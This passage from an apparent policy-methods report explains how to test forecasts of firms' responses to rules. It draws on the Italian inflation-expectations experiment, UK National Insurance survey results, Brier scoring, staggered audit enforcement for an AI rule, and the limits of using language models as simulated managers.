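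The information changed firms' inflation expectations, which in turn changed their decisions. For each extra percentage point of inflation reported to them, firms raised their one-year forecast by about 0.55 points. Firms that expected inflation to be one point higher had cut employment by 0.7% after a year, and the cut was still growing. Payroll records gave similar results to the firms' own reports, so the finding does not depend on managers reporting their staff numbers honestly.

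The study also shows why a single questionnaire can mislead about timing. One piece of information had largely stopped affecting expectations within six months, but the Bank of Italy repeated the treatment for years. A manager who reads one vignette about an AI rule may forget it within months, whereas a firm under a real rule keeps hearing about it from lawyers, customers and the regulator.

Even an estimate based on records of real conduct may not hold in another country or period. In an earlier experiment in New Zealand, higher inflation expectations led firms to hire and invest more, the opposite of what happened in Italy. Coibion and colleagues explain that Italian firms took higher inflation as a sign of a worsening economy. Within Italy, the effect on employment disappeared while interest rates were near their lowest possible level. A country that borrows another's estimate could therefore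 get the direction of the effect wrong.

A statistical office could adapt the method by adding a text about an AI duty to a business survey it already runs, showing it to randomly chosen firms, and keeping firms in the same groups for several years. Records of the outcome would be hard to find. Payroll records list every employee, but few countries have a register of companies' AI systems. The office would have to use product listings, job advertisements or audit filings. A law requiring every audit to be filed in a public register would help by creating the data. The control firms could still read about the duty elsewhere, as the Italian firms could look up inflation, so the office would be measuring the effect of an official reminder.

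### Scoring forecasts after a rule starts

Researchers can also record firms' forecasts before a rule applies and compare them with what happens. The United Kingdom announced in autumn 2024 that employers' National Insurance contributions, a payroll tax, would rise from 13.8% to 15% in April 2025. Yotzov, Bloom and colleagues (2025), in *The expected impact of changes in National Insurance Contributions on UK firms*, analysed answers from 2,299 firms about how they expected to respond. The same panel of finance chiefs reported between August and October 2025 what their firms had done. The Bank of England's *Latest results from the Decision Maker Panel survey* (2025) compares those reports with the earlier expectations.

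| Response to the tax rise | Expected | Reported | Reported ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower profit margins | 62% | 64% | 1.03 |
| Higher prices | 56% | 37% | 0.66 |
| Fewer employees | 53% | 44% | 0.83 |
| Lower wages | 38% | 17% | 0.45 |

The ratios run from 0.45 to 1.03, so the invented range of 30% to 100% is plausible for a change that firms understood well, though the ratios are based on the number of firms that responded, not on how much each firm changed. They also vary too much for a single discount to work. Firms' expectations were furthest off on wages, possibly because the legal minimum wage rose by 6.7% in the same month. The order of the responses mostly held, except that firms had expected price rises to be slightly more common than job cuts, and job cuts turned out to be more common.

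Both columns contain firms' own reports, and respondents had to judge what their firm would have done without the tax rise. The published shares also don't show how well individual firms predicted their own behaviour. Since 53% expected to cut staff and 44% reported doing so, the share of firms that both expected and reported cuts could be anywhere from 0% to 44%. A regulator who wants to score forecasts should therefore keep each firm's earlier answer and match it to the later one.

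Everyone also has to forecast the same quantity for the same date. Yotzov and colleagues calculated that the tax rise had lowered firms' expected employment growth over the next year by 1.4 percentage points. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official forecaster, expected the rise to reduce labour supply by 0.2% by 2029–30. We cannot use employment in 2026 to judge which figure is more accurate, because they measure different things over different periods.

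For an AI rule, researchers could ask each firm for the probability that it will have hired an outside auditor by a given date. The Brier score, a standard measure of such forecasts, is the squared gap between that probability and the result (1 if the firm hired an auditor, 0 if it didn't). A firm that said 80% scores 0.04 if it hires the auditor and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A firm that always says 50% scores 0.25, so an average above 0.25 is worse than answering 50% every time. Researchers could also divide the share of firms that hired an auditor by the average probability all the firms gave, and use this measured figure for the next rule in place of the invented 30% to 100%.

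Researchers could use some existing surveys to check managers' predictions cheaply. In mid-2026, Rost and Stephany recorded what German managers expected AI to do to their hiring over the next two years. The quarterly survey also asks about total headcount, so researchers could check those expectations in 2028, but only partly, because total headcount doesn't separate new entry-level staff from other staff.

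### Several respondents, and a staggered start

The worked forecast treated "half of covered firms judge themselves covered" as a fact about firms, but a survey would usually get that figure by asking one person at each firm. Rost and Stephany post their questionnaires to chief executives. In an earlier wave, about 73% of the people who answered were chief executives or board members, and 7% had no management role. That sample is good for a question about hiring, but less good for one about whether a rule covers a particular product.

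No published survey experiment on AI rules appears to have questioned several people in each firm, but an invented example shows what that would add. Researchers ask a lawyer and an engineer in each covered firm whether the rule applies. Half of the lawyers and half of the engineers say yes, and the two agree in 70% of firms. Both say yes in 35% of firms, both say no in 35%, and they disagree in 30%. If a firm acts only when both say yes, 35% of covered firms treat themselves as covered. If one yes is enough, 65% do. The forecast cut then ranges from 0.7% to 4.2% instead of 1% to 3.2%. Researchers could narrow the range by asking how firms settle such disagreements, which they wouldn't have known to ask if they had surveyed only the lawyers.

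The most direct evidence would come from randomising how the rule itself is enforced. Experiments with pollution auditors and inspectors in Gujarat show that a regulator can do this. An AI regulator could randomly choose 200 of 400 covered firms to file an audit this year, have the rest file next year, and compare the two groups' use of AI. With a baseline near 50%, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 14 percentage points. The groups would be too small to detect the 1% to 3% effects in the worked forecast, but the comparison could detect large changes, such as firms withdrawing a type of product.

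Firms that start later know the duty is coming, so some will prepare early and the measured difference will be too small. Early firms also face less competition for scarce auditors, so they may find compliance easier than if everyone started at once. Legislatures may think it unfair to impose a cost on some competitors a year before others. A milder option is to apply the duty to everyone on one date and randomize only the order of inspections. That would measure the effect of an inspection, but not of the duty.

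### Language models as simulated managers

Managers are hard to recruit, so researchers have begun to ask whether a language model could answer for them. The closest recent work on AI policy simulates the public instead of managers. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) starts from measures that members of the public suggested against harms from AI in the media. The 31 measures against political manipulation can be combined in more than two billion ways, far too many to test on people.

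A model rewrote short stories about the harm as if a chosen set of measures were in force. A model aligned with public ratings then scored how severe and widespread the harm was in each version. A search program looked for sets that reduced the harm, that a panel of experts judged cheap and that the public ranked highly. The results depended heavily on how the researchers weighted these aims. The program chose a few cheap, popular measures when the weights were equal, but many measures when harm reduction counted most.

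Barnett and colleagues say that their scores reflect how much harm people think a measure would prevent, not how much it would actually prevent. They did not simulate managers or compare the model with companies' decisions. They summarize earlier studies as showing that models sometimes predict treatment effects better than human forecasters do, and that models predict averages better than the behaviour of specific groups in particular circumstances. Simulated answers also tend to be too alike and can caricature the people they stand for. Compliance officers in firms under a new rule are a specific group in unusual circumstances, and they know things that are not in any model's training data, such as what their last audit cost.

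Even a perfect simulation of a manager's survey answer would reproduce the gap between what managers say and what firms do. In the worked forecast, a model could at best refine the 16% figure, and it could also make that figure look more precise than it is. Ten thousand simulated managers would give a margin of error of about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, but that margin measures how much one model's answers vary, not how much firms differ.

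A model may have read the results of old experiments, so checking its predictions against them is not a fair test. The 2019 findings, for example, have been public for seven years. The German conjoint experiment by Ehrgott and colleagues would be a cleaner test because it still appears to have no published results. Researchers could have several models answer its questionnaire as German managers, publish the predicted effects, and compare them with the firms' choices when those appear. They could set a benchmark in advance by calculating the typical error of a survey of 200 real managers. If a model does no better than that, it is better used to draft versions of a rule and find ambiguous wording before the real survey begins.
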